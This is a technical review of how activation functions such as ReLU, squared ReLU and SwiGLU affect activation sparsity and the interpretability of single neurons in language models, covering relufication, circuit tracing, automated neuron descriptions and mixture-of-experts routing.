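Replacing SwiGLU with ReGLU lowered performance by less than one percentage point in both studies. Ungated ReLU did worse than ReGLU in the first study and about as well in the second. Neither result suggests that a large model has to lose six points by using ReLU, so the 70B model's drop was probably due to an abrupt conversion with too little retraining.

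### Squared ReLU and newer conversions

Zhang and colleagues' fourth function was squared ReLU, written ReLU²:

ReLU²(x) = max(0, x)²

Zhang and colleagues considered squared ReLU the best choice for fast models because it matched SwiGLU's accuracy and stayed accurate with more of its neurons switched off. Squaring widens the gap between strong and weak activations, so pre-activations of 0.1 and 2, which differ by a factor of 20, produce activations that differ by a factor of 400. A list of a neuron's strongest activations might therefore cover more of its total effect than with plain ReLU, but Zhang and colleagues did not study what the neurons respond to.

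Some released models have since used squared ReLU. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) measured 92.7% exact zeros in one of them, NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B. It also tracked a small squared-ReLU model during training. The share of zeros started at about 50%, as expected if random weights make half of the pre-activations negative, and quickly rose to 82%, although nothing in the training objective rewarded zeros. Zhu and colleagues used this sparsity to save memory during training by storing only the non-zero activations.

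More training seems to widen the difference between ReLU and smooth functions in the share of neurons that are active. *Sparsing Law* (2024) compares models of several sizes trained with ReLU and with SiLU. As the amount of training data grew, the share of active neurons fell towards a limit in the ReLU models and rose towards a limit in the SiLU models, while performance stayed comparable. The SiLU figures depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active.

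In December 2026, Lomeli and colleagues at Meta reported that ordinary relufication levels off below 80% zeros in gated models. Their alternative, model casting, lets engineers choose the share of zeros in advance. They apply Kong and colleagues' cutoff at zero to every gate, rather than only to selected neurons, then continue training with a penalty on large gate outputs. The penalty increases when the share of zeros is below the target and decreases when it is above.

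Without retraining, applying this cutoff to only 2% of Llama's neurons had doubled its perplexity. After model casting, a version with 90% zeros and a gate matrix that needs less computation had a loss 0.93% higher than a standard SwiGLU model's, or about 2% higher perplexity. With enough training, a model can learn to do without the negative side of the gate, though these models usually received more training after the switch than before it. Lomeli and colleagues don't report whether the models handle grammar as well as the originals, and grammar is where the cutoff did the most specific damage without retraining.

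Because the gate matrix needs less computation, the saving can exceed the usual limit of a factor of three. At 90% zeros, the MLP layers ran 3.3 times as fast on a GPU, compared with 2.1 times for a standard gate. At equal quality, the design reduced computation by a factor of 3.2. TEAL and top-p, which need no retraining and treat small values as zero while the model runs, reduced it by a factor of 1.6 at most.

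### Few active neurons, or clear ones?

TEAL shows that a model's activations can become sparser without its neurons becoming easier to understand. It removes only weak activations and doesn't change the weights, so a polysemantic neuron will still fire strongly on much the same unrelated texts as before.

Within a single model, too, sparsity doesn't determine how interpretable a neuron is. One neuron might fire on 5% of tokens, all of them place names, and another on five unrelated kinds of token that make up 1% each. Both are at zero on 95% of tokens, but the first is easier to interpret. A neuron that fires on every token beginning with a space would be less sparse than either, yet its meaning is clear.

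None of the speed studies appears to have rated what individual neurons respond to. Cetin and colleagues come closest, by counting how many neurons fire on different tokens. The counts were lowest for predictable fragments, such as "doesn" and parts of web addresses, and highest for informative words, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde". They describe sparsity as an interpretable view of the model's behaviour, but it shows only where the model uses more of its capacity, not what any of the neurons contribute.

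There also seems to be no published study that rated one model's neurons before and after relufication. The best evidence comes from small models in which ReLU stayed the same and only the number of active neurons changed. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained five-layer models on simple children's stories. In the sparse model, each layer kept its eight strongest activations and set the rest to zero. They had GPT-4o-mini describe 100 random neurons from each model. It then used the descriptions to judge whether a neuron was active in 20 new texts, a test on which guessing would score 0.5.

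| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow ReLU | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| ReLU with the same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| ReLU with the same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

All four models use ReLU and so have exact zeros, yet the three without a limit scored much closer to guessing than to a perfect 1, so ReLU alone was not enough to make neurons clear. The strict limit raised the score by 0.2 at the same width, well outside the margin of error. It also made single predictions easier to trace. After the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the full model gave to "eat".

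This gain needed width as well as sparsity. The sparse model has eight times as many neurons as the ReLU model that matches its loss. When Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP layer to imitate the sparse one, each dense neuron combined the roles of about 150 sparse neurons. Too little width may explain why neurons in Bricken and colleagues' models stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time. Competition is another possible cause of the gain, since keeping only the top eight neurons active makes neurons suppress each other, much as SoLU does.

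The sparse model used about 0.1% of its neurons on each token. Relufied Falcon uses 6% and Nemotron-H about 7%, so there is little reason to expect their neurons to be as clear. The penalised ReGLU model from Cetin and colleagues is much closer, at 0.5%, but more than 30% of its neurons were dead until the researchers began resetting the weights of dead neurons during training.

Zhang and colleagues have released their four 1.3-billion-parameter models, which differ in activation function but share their data and parameter count. Raters could use them to compare ReLU, ReGLU and SwiGLU neurons, a comparison that is still missing, without training new models. Relufication would allow a closer comparison, because each neuron in the converted model starts out as a particular neuron in the original, and raters could score the two as a pair. To separate the effect of ReLU from that of further training,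 they would also need a copy of the original trained on the same extra text without switching to ReLU, like the baseline Lomeli and colleagues used.

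## How few neurons a gated model needs on each token

In a SwiGLU or GeGLU model, nearly every neuron has a non-zero activation on every token, but many of those activations may be too weak to matter. Researchers test this by removing some activations and measuring what changes. The number of neurons a model needs depends heavily on the task. About 200 can be enough for one grammatical choice in an 8-billion-parameter model, while models of about that size need more than 100,000 per token to predict ordinary text.

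### Tracing one choice through the neurons

Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of neurons that is enough to produce this preference. For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 more to test it. The two sentences in a pair differ in whether the noun that controls the verb is singular or plural. The method has four steps:

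1. Record every neuron's activation on both sentences of each pair.
2. Estimate how much each neuron's change in activation contributes to the preference for one verb form over the other. This estimate is the neuron's attribution.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest attributions and fix all the others at their average activation.
4. Measure how much of the preference survives.

The measure in step 4 is called faithfulness:

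faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one, and m_none is the value of m when every neuron is set to its average. If m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 with every neuron at its average and 3.8 for the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.3 / 3.5, or 0.94. Arora and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which setting only the circuit's neurons to their averages should remove the preference for the correct verb form.

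For step 2, they first used an existing method called Integrated Gradients. It multiplies the change in a neuron's activation by the average gradient at several points between the two activation values. The gradient is the effect of a tiny change in the activation. They got better results with RelP, which needs only one gradient calculation. RelP holds the nonlinear parts of the model fixed at their current values, which makes the rest easier to divide into contributions.

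Gated neurons need a correction here because they multiply two values. A SwiGLU neuron with a gate value of 2 and an up value of 3 has an activation of 2 × σ(2) × 3 ≈ 5.28. If σ(2) is held fixed, multiplying each value by its gradient credits 5.28 to the gate and 5.28 to the up value, which together are twice the activation. RelP therefore halves both credits.

With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, counting a neuron at two token positions as two. The model has 458,752 neurons, but the 200 only account for the choice between two verb forms and could not predict text by themselves. A neuron that raises "has" and "have" equally cancels out of the measure, however much it matters to the prediction. The neurons outside the circuit also still supply whatever the test sentences have in common, such as the expectation that a verb comes next.

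### Activations, outputs and sparse autoencoders

Earlier circuit studies made neurons look worse than this, partly because they used the MLP layer's output as the baseline. Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times as large when they built them from output coordinates instead of neuron activations, even though the output in Llama 3.1 8B has only 4,096 coordinates and the layer has 14,336 neurons.

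If a single neuron distinguishes singular from plural, a circuit of neurons needs only that one. A circuit of output coordinates needs thousands, because the neuron's output vector is nonzero in nearly every coordinate. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations work better because neurons, unlike output coordinates, form a privileged basis. The highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model.

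The researchers then compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders that had eight times as many features as the layer's output has coordinates. With Integrated Gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than feature circuits for the same faithfulness, but using RelP closed the gap. Autoencoders reconstruct the model's activations imperfectly, so feature circuits, unlike neuron circuits, could include the reconstruction error as an extra component, which has no interpretation.

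Results were similar for Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which use GeGLU. Arora and colleagues speculate that the switch to gated layers let models represent more features without losing sparsity, but they didn't test an ungated model. Equal circuit size doesn't show that neurons are as easy to interpret as features. Arora and colleagues note that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

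### From Dallas to Austin

A second task used 50 questions that the model can answer in two steps. For example, it can answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first identifying Texas and then its capital. For this question, 257 neurons had high enough attribution to enter the circuit. Arora and colleagues picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

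To test these labels, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This is good evidence that some readable neurons do what their labels suggest, but it provides little evidence about the other 234 neurons, because the researchers chose the 23 for being readable.

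One neuron in the "say a capital" group, which works through its negative pole, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. The neuron seems to control what kind of answer the model gives, and a model that answers "Texas" instead of "Austin" may still encode the capital. This result may be compatible with Shone and Dunlap's finding that it usually takes many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, because the kind of answer could depend on one neuron even if each fact depends on many.

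### Removing all but the strongest activations

Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire measured sparsity on general text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router picks a few experts in each layer for every token. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. For every token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the loss by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise by 0.058, and perplexity would rise by about 6%.

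The share removed is almost the same as the 92.7% of exact zeros that Zhu and colleagues measured in a squared-ReLU model, though skipping exact zeros doesn't reduce accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also report that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in its top or bottom 3%. Reading a neuron's highest and lowest activations therefore covers most of its effect on typical text.

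Loss can rise only slightly even when particular abilities are damaged. Tigges and colleagues report that double-negative activations, where the gate and up values are both negative, help restore reasoning in the reduced model.

A rule that keeps only strong activations removes nearly all double negatives, because SiLU never goes below −0.28. With an up value of −3, a double-negative activation can't exceed 0.84. A gate value of 2 and an up value of 3 give 5.28, and a double negative would need an up value of about −19 to match that. Weak activations can still be useful, as the grammar tests in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* showed.

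This may not show up in the average loss, because most tokens in ordinary text don't require long reasoning, while one wrong step can ruin a long argument. Suppose an argument has 500 steps and removing activations raises the chance of an error at each step from 0.1% to 0.3%. The chance of finishing without an error falls from 61% to 22%.

The choice of test text matters for the same reason. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the results came from and proposed testing unusual ones, including gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Safety researchers care most about unexpected behaviour, and a model might need many more neurons, or different ones, on unusual text.

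### A smaller share but a larger number

The Goodfire result came from one model. inneratom-ai reversed the test by fixing the permitted rise in loss at 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Six were mixtures of experts, and the other 17 were dense models, which use the whole MLP layer on every token.

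In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. The two trends are compatible because the number needed is the share multiplied by the total, and the total grew much faster than the share fell. In the Gemma 3 family:

| | Gemma 3 270M | Gemma 3 27B | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total neurons | about 37,000 | about 1.33 million | × 36 |
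| Share needed per token | 37.9% | 21.5% | × 0.57 |
| Neurons needed per token | about 14,000 | about 286,000 | × 20 |

To get by with 14,000 neurons per token, the larger model would have to need only about 1% of its total.

A falling share means a researcher can ignore more of the model on any one token. But someone who wants to account for a whole prediction has to explain all the neurons that remain, and the largest Gemma model has 20 times as many of these as the smallest. inneratom-ai therefore disputes Goodfire's description of neural networks as "already clean", at least on sparsity.

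Allowing the loss to rise by a fixed percentage may somewhat exaggerate the increase in neurons needed. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. If the loss were 3.0 for the small model and 2.0 for the large one, the permitted rises would be 0.087 and 0.058. The large model would then have to stay closer to its original predictions, which takes more neurons. This is unlikely to explain a 20-fold difference, but repeating the test with a fixed absolute rise would show whether it does.

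The increase may also have little to do with how many neurons each layer uses. In the two Granite mixture-of-experts models that inneratom-ai compared, it came mostly from the larger model having more layers.

### The shared expert and the router

inneratom-ai also questioned how Goodfire counted neurons. Besides the experts that the router chooses, each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched and did not include it in the 92.2%. inneratom-ai calculated that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert counts too, instead of 7.8%. That implies a shared expert of about 512 neurons:

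(320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) ≈ 18%

This count is a little unfair to Goodfire because it keeps every neuron in the shared expert, however weak. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them on a typical token to stay within the same rise in loss. That is about 1.5 times the share in the first count, but the model can still do without most of its active neurons.

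The router can also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons receive only the tokens that the router sends to that expert. Suppose a neuron would respond to "loan", "river" and "Monday", but the router sends its expert only text about finance. The neuron's strongest activations will all be on words like "loan", so it will seem to have one meaning.

inneratom-ai found that expert neurons look unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, the researchers then grouped the same tokens with k-means, a standard method for sorting similar items together, instead of using the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent clarity came from sorting the tokens.

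That clarity is still useful to someone interpreting a mixture-of-experts model, since the neuron never processes the tokens that the router sends elsewhere. But it can't be attributed to SwiGLU and may not carry over to dense SwiGLU models. It's also unclear how far the criticism applies to Goodfire's results, because inneratom-ai has not run the check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

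### Do GeGLU and SwiGLU models differ?

The dense models allow a rough comparison of activation functions, because Gemma 3 uses GeGLU and the other three families use SwiGLU. The families cover different ranges of size, so the last column gives the average increase per doubling of the parameter count.

| Family | Function | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
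| Gemma 3 | GeGLU | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 58% |
| Qwen3 | SwiGLU | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 49% |
| OLMo | SwiGLU | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 35% |
| Granite | SwiGLU | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 18% |

Gemma 3 has the steepest increase, but Qwen3 is closer to Gemma 3 than to either of the other SwiGLU families. SwiGLU models of similar size also differ, with Granite's 8-billion-parameter model needing 170,000 neurons per token and OLMo's 7-billion-parameter model needing 105,000. Something other than the activation function must cause this difference, and it could equally explain Gemma's steeper increase. The families also differ in training data, depth and width, and one GeGLU family is not enough to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the activation function.

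Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, found similar trends in GeGLU and SwiGLU models with a different method. They kept the activations with the largest absolute values until these made up a chosen share of the layer's total absolute value. For example, if the activations are 5, −3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and the share is 80%, the rule keeps the first two and removes 60% of the neurons. They then looked for the highest sparsity at which a model kept 99% of its accuracy on nine tests.

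This limit tended to rise with model size in Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Szatkowski and colleagues attribute the small deviations from this trend to uneven growth in depth and width, especially in Qwen, and not to the activation function. In Gemma 3, the limit also varied substantially between tests, which is another reason not to rely on a single average for a model.

They also compared different parts of the gated layer. The full activations, after the multiplication, tolerated the most sparsity. Gate outputs, which have passed through an activation function, tolerated only about as much as up values, which have not. In these models, the sparsity therefore seems to come more from multiplying the two readings than from the curve of GELU or SiLU. A layer with four neurons shows how this can happen:

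| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Largest as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate output | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Up value | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Activation | 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 69% |

Only the first neuron is high on both readings, so the product concentrates most of the total there.

The gap is much larger when the comparison is with an ungated ReLU model. OPT-6.7B has about 524,000 neurons, and only about 3% of them, or 16,000, are non-zero on a typical token. OLMo's model of about the same size needs 105,000, even when loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. But OLMo trained on far more text, and ReLU's hard zero may not be the main reason for the gap, since Llama 7B still used 38% of its neurons on each token after relufication.

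## Written descriptions of single neurons, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen3

Writing a short description of a neuron and checking whether it predicts when the neuron fires is a more direct test of interpretability than counting the neurons a model needs on each token. Researchers have applied this test to both GELU and SwiGLU models. In 2023, researchers at OpenAI judged 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, which uses GELU, to be interpretable. In October 2026, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, which uses SwiGLU, have one main job. The two percentages come from different measurements, so the activation function may not explain the gap between them.

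### GPT-4 describes the neurons of GPT-2 XL

GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 neurons. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe every one of them. The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, together with the activation on each token, and writes a short description.
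2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token on a scale from 0 to 10.
3. The correlation between the predicted and the real activations is the explanation score.

According to *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), GPT-4 wrote each description from the top 20 of 50,000 passages. For scoring, the researchers often mixed strongly activating passages with random ones, because many neurons fire so rarely that random text contains few examples of them firing.

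The scores were low, averaging 0.151. About 5,200 neurons, or 1.7%, scored above 0.7, and about one in 300 reached 0.8. According to OpenAI's shorter article of the same title, most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models.

Even a score of 0.7 doesn't prove that a neuron has a single meaning. As with universal neurons, the correlation can reach about 0.71 even if the description covers only one of two equally common meanings. A neuron with one clear meaning can also score low if GPT-4 misses the meaning or predicts activation strength badly.

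The low scores were only partly due to the tools. Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in the activation space that GPT-4 could explain well, adjusting each direction to raise its score. In layer 10, these directions averaged 0.718, while the neurons averaged 0.147. The model and scoring method were the same, so the tools could produce high scores when there was something describable to find. The comparison favours the directions because the researchers optimised them for the score. But *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* reports a similar result for learned sparse features, which scored higher than neurons under the same method without being chosen for their scores.

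OpenAI also trained models with different activation functions, including a sparse one suggested by team member Gabriel Goh, and reported that this improved explanation scores. The article doesn't state how large the improvement was or how much worse the models became at prediction. That loss can be large, as it was in the first SoLU models. The result suggests that an activation function can affect how well descriptions fit, but it is weak evidence about SwiGLU, which almost never outputs an exact zero.

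### Correlation and cause

A description can predict activations without capturing what the neuron contributes to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore had a second score, which measures how well the model works when the predicted activations replace the real ones:

ablation score = 1 − (change in predictions with simulated activations) / (change in predictions with the neuron fixed at its average)

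If fixing a neuron at its average changes the model's predictions by 0.010 and using the simulated activations changes them by 0.004, the score is 0.6. This test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) was much less favourable to the GPT-2 XL descriptions. It treated each description as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. Even the descriptions GPT-4 was most confident in had high error rates. The paper also tested whether the neurons played a causal role in how the model handled the concepts, and found little or no evidence that they did.

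### Two descriptions for each neuron in Llama

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), most of them at the interpretability organisation Transluce, extended the method to a SwiGLU model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. They described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Because a gated neuron's activation can be positive or negative, they collected the most positive and most negative examples separately and wrote one description for each set.

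The two poles often had related meanings. One neuron activates most positively on words such as "eastern" and "east coast", and most negatively in texts about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest. Someone who combined the two sets of texts might conclude that the neuron responds to American geography, and would miss that its sign separates east from west.

Choi and colleagues also changed how they wrote and scored descriptions. Their main describer, GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on successful descriptions, wrote 25 candidates for each pole, and they kept the highest-scoring one. This selection makes a large difference. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86. In the worst, the neuron was described as a detector of "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", and in the best, as a detector of word fragments such as "ab",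 "stab" and "LAB".

The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict activations. They then compared the automatic descriptions with those of a human expert, one of the authors, on one pole of each of 100 random neurons. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron and could revise a description after seeing its score. As a check, the researchers repeated the scoring with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had no special training, prompting it as Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4.

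| Model predicting the activations | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned for the task | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 70B, prompted only | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automatic descriptions scored higher than the human ones with both predictors, whereas GPT-4's descriptions in 2023 had been worse than those of humans. But the scores depend far more on the predictor than on who or what wrote the descriptions. The same descriptions of the same neurons score 0.23 higher when a fine-tuned model makes the predictions. Choi and colleagues warn that such a model may learn links between descriptions and activations that a person would not recognise, and so give higher scores to descriptions that people find less clear.

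The scores for each pole come from 20 strongly activating passages and five random ones, so they mainly reflect strong activations. When the researchers used the descriptions to study particular model behaviours, some of the neurons that mattered had weaker activations that the descriptions might not cover. They also found "bible" neurons active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They consider superposition as one explanation, but these neurons might also write something useful in both kinds of text, as Llama's "John" neuron does.

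### What counts as one job

Cammarata, who made the 2026 estimate, knew the earlier result well, having started the OpenAI project that described GPT-2 XL's neurons. Cammarata contrasts that estimate with the median score of 0 out of 14 that a rater gave the neurons of a one-layer ReLU model. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood.

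The 1.7% is the share of neurons whose descriptions predicted their activations well, while the 90% comes from judging whether a pole's activations belong together. A pole can pass the second test and fail the first. Llama's average score was 0.38, so if no score is negative, at most 54% of its poles (0.38 / 0.7) could reach the old threshold of 0.7. Qwen3-32B could score better than Llama, but there's no reason to expect 90% of its poles to pass the 2023 test.

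Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how far down into the weak activations one looks. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him. Cammarata counts these weak responses as offshoots of one job, but a stricter judge could count them separately.

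Different ways of choosing the cut-off can also lead to different but correct descriptions of the same neuron. Suppose that in every million tokens, the *Titanic* neuron fires once on the ship, at a strength near 100, and nine times on other voyages and steam engines, at a strength of 20. Someone who reads only activations above half the maximum will see a neuron about the *Titanic*, while someone who reads the top ten activations per million tokens will see the ship in one example out of ten.

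Some neurons seem to have separate functions only because of flaws in the tools used to describe them. Several activations of the *Titanic* neuron looked unrelated, but they all came just before the word "boat". The tool used only the text before each activation, so it missed what the neuron was helping to predict.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new meanings from old ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step follows from the one before, even though the final set of inputs looks arbitrary. Superposition, by contrast, would put concepts on the same neuron just because they rarely occur together. The distinction matters for understanding how networks learn, but any description of the finished neuron still has to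 mention both the letters and the phrase.

The estimate deserves some caution because Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. In the relatively small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted. Cammarata also advises against treating any single score as precise.

### Modes and stricter tests in Qwen3.6

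In November 2026, Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published more formal tests. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the mixture-of-experts model in which they had found that the strongest 8% of activations have most of the effect.

For each of a neuron's activations, the researchers traced which earlier neurons had driven it and how its output affected later neurons. They then clustered the activations by the similarity of these connections rather than by topic, and each cluster is a mode. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's effect, and the rest had only a few modes.

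This method can group texts that share no topic if the model processes them in the same way, and it can give little weight to a second meaning that hardly affects the output. This is useful for learning what a neuron does in the model, but it makes the results hard to compare with those of the 2023 work, which tested whether a description predicted a neuron's activations, regardless of how much they affected the output.

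AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways. In the first, a judge model used a description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This is an easy contrast, because random text rarely resembles the passages that make a neuron fire. For a neuron that fires on passages about Colorado, for example, a passage about Utah would be a harder test. Choi and colleagues had already found that people who use descriptions to steer a model need to know about such near misses.

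An accuracy of 95% can also mean many false alarms if a neuron fires rarely. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage per thousand, and the judge is right 95% of the time both on those passages and on the rest. In 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 where the neuron fires strongly and wrongly flag about 5,000 others.

The second test resembles the ablation score from 2023. The researchers removed a neuron, put simulated activations in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. The simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. For example, if removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, the simulation would repair about 5.8. This is the best evidence that the descriptions capture something the model uses, and it is much stronger than the correlations that Bills and colleagues mostly reported. The result applies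 only where activations are strong, which is also where Tigges and colleagues found descriptions to be most precise.

In the third test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that only summarised a few familiar passages would be unlikely to produce such text. However, text written from a description tests only the meaning described, so it can't reveal a second, unrelated meaning that the neuron may have.

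### Five meanings per neuron, or one?

*NeuronScope* (2026), another study of SwiGLU and GeGLU neurons, gives a very different impression. It uses several AI agents to break a neuron's behaviour into simple conditions, then groups conditions with similar meanings. In layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, one version of the method found about five groups per neuron. For example, a neuron could have one group for words that express causes and another for uses of prepositions.

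This doesn't directly contradict Cammarata or Tigges and colleagues. A method that groups conditions by meaning could easily separate the *Titanic* from steam engines, which Cammarata would treat as one job with an offshoot. *NeuronScope* and Cammarata both studied SwiGLU models, so the difference between five meanings and one can't come from the activation function. The difference probably owes much to how each study counted meanings.

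*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to split mixed units into clearer ones, seems at first to offer stronger evidence against neurons. It compared the original units of two small gated models with trained features, such as those of sparse autoencoders. In one test, a language model wrote a description of a unit and then used it to predict whether the unit would be active in new examples. In another, a judge had to find the one passage among five that didn't activate the unit, so guessing would score 20%.

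| Model and layer | Description test: original units | Description test: trained features | Odd-one-out test: original units | Odd-one-out test: trained features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 16 | 62.1 | 71.4–80.7 | 20.3 | 23.7–32.3 |
| Gemma 3 270M, layer 13 | 63.4 | 73.3–81.9 | 20.5 | 24.5–34.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, layer 21 | 64.5 | 69.8–78.3 | 21.6 | 24.3–25.9 |

The original units did worse than every kind of trained feature, with odd-one-out scores close to chance. But these units are the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, not neurons in the sense of hidden units with their own activations. The layer produces this output by combining its neurons' output vectors. Unlike neurons, the coordinates don't form a privileged basis, and Arora and colleagues had also found them much worse than neurons for building circuits. The *DUNE* results therefore don't show that GeGLU or SwiGLU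 neurons are hard to describe.

The study is more useful as a warning that a description can score highly without explaining all of a unit's activations. The description "mathematical limits and infinity" scored 0.93 out of 1 for one of the Gemma units, but the passages that activated the unit also included one about a chicken restaurant and one about the federal no-fly list.

The threshold for "active" also changed the results. The usual rule counted a unit as active above 1% of its maximum. When Bağcı and colleagues raised this to 25%, the score of the units they had split rose from 75.9 to 85.5, higher than any competing method at that threshold. A low threshold penalises units that rarely output exact zeros, because it counts many weak, nearly irrelevant activations as active. The same problem would affect a comparison of ReLU neurons with SwiGLU neurons, which might favour ReLU only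 because of the threshold.

### Which texts should a description predict?

All of these results depend on the text that researchers use to find and test a neuron's meaning, so testingthewaters's objection to Goodfire's sparsity result also applies to the descriptions. According to that objection, a useful explanation should help someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The proposed tests include gibberish, malicious prompts, glitch tokens (odd tokens or sequences that can make a model behave strangely), and system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in the later stages of training.

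These proposals don't show that any of Goodfire's descriptions would fail. But OpenAI had raised the same concern in 2023, noting that even high-scoring descriptions might do badly on unfamiliar text because they only describe a correlation. Choi and colleagues' work gives a concrete reason to take the concern seriously, because at least 109 Llama neurons had a candidate description mentioning the special markers that structure a chat. Ordinary web pages don't contain these markers, so a researcher who used only such pages would never see what makes these neurons fire.

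### Can SwiGLU take the credit?

The four main studies differ in nearly everything that could affect the result:

| Study | Model | Function | What the researchers assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | GELU | Predicted activations of neurons | 1.7% score above 0.7 |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | SwiGLU | Predicted activations of poles | Average of 0.61, or 0.38 with a prompted predictor |
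| Cammarata | Qwen3, 32 billion | SwiGLU | Number of jobs per pole | About 90% have one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6, 35 billion, mixture of experts | SwiGLU | Modes of neurons, and tests of descriptions | Most have one dominant mode |

The closest comparison is between Bills et al. and Choi et al., the only two studies that used nearly the same score. The average rose from 0.151 in the first to 0.61 in the second. The second average falls to 0.38 when a prompted model makes the predictions, so half of the gain can't come from the neurons. The other half could come from SwiGLU, but Choi et al. also chose the best of 25 descriptions, scored each pole separately, and used different text.

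Model size probably doesn't explain the remaining gain. Among the models that OpenAI tested, larger ones had much lower scores, so Llama should have done worse than GPT-2 XL. Llama trained on far more text, however, and better training could have reversed that trend. Cammarata credits both better tools and modern models, and supports the second point with an image network called InceptionV1. When researchers first studied it, almost none of the neurons in its last layer were interpretable. With architectural changes that help deep layers learn, but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them were. This suggests that architecture can greatly affect how interpretable neurons are, but Cammarata doesn't attribute the improvement to the activation function.

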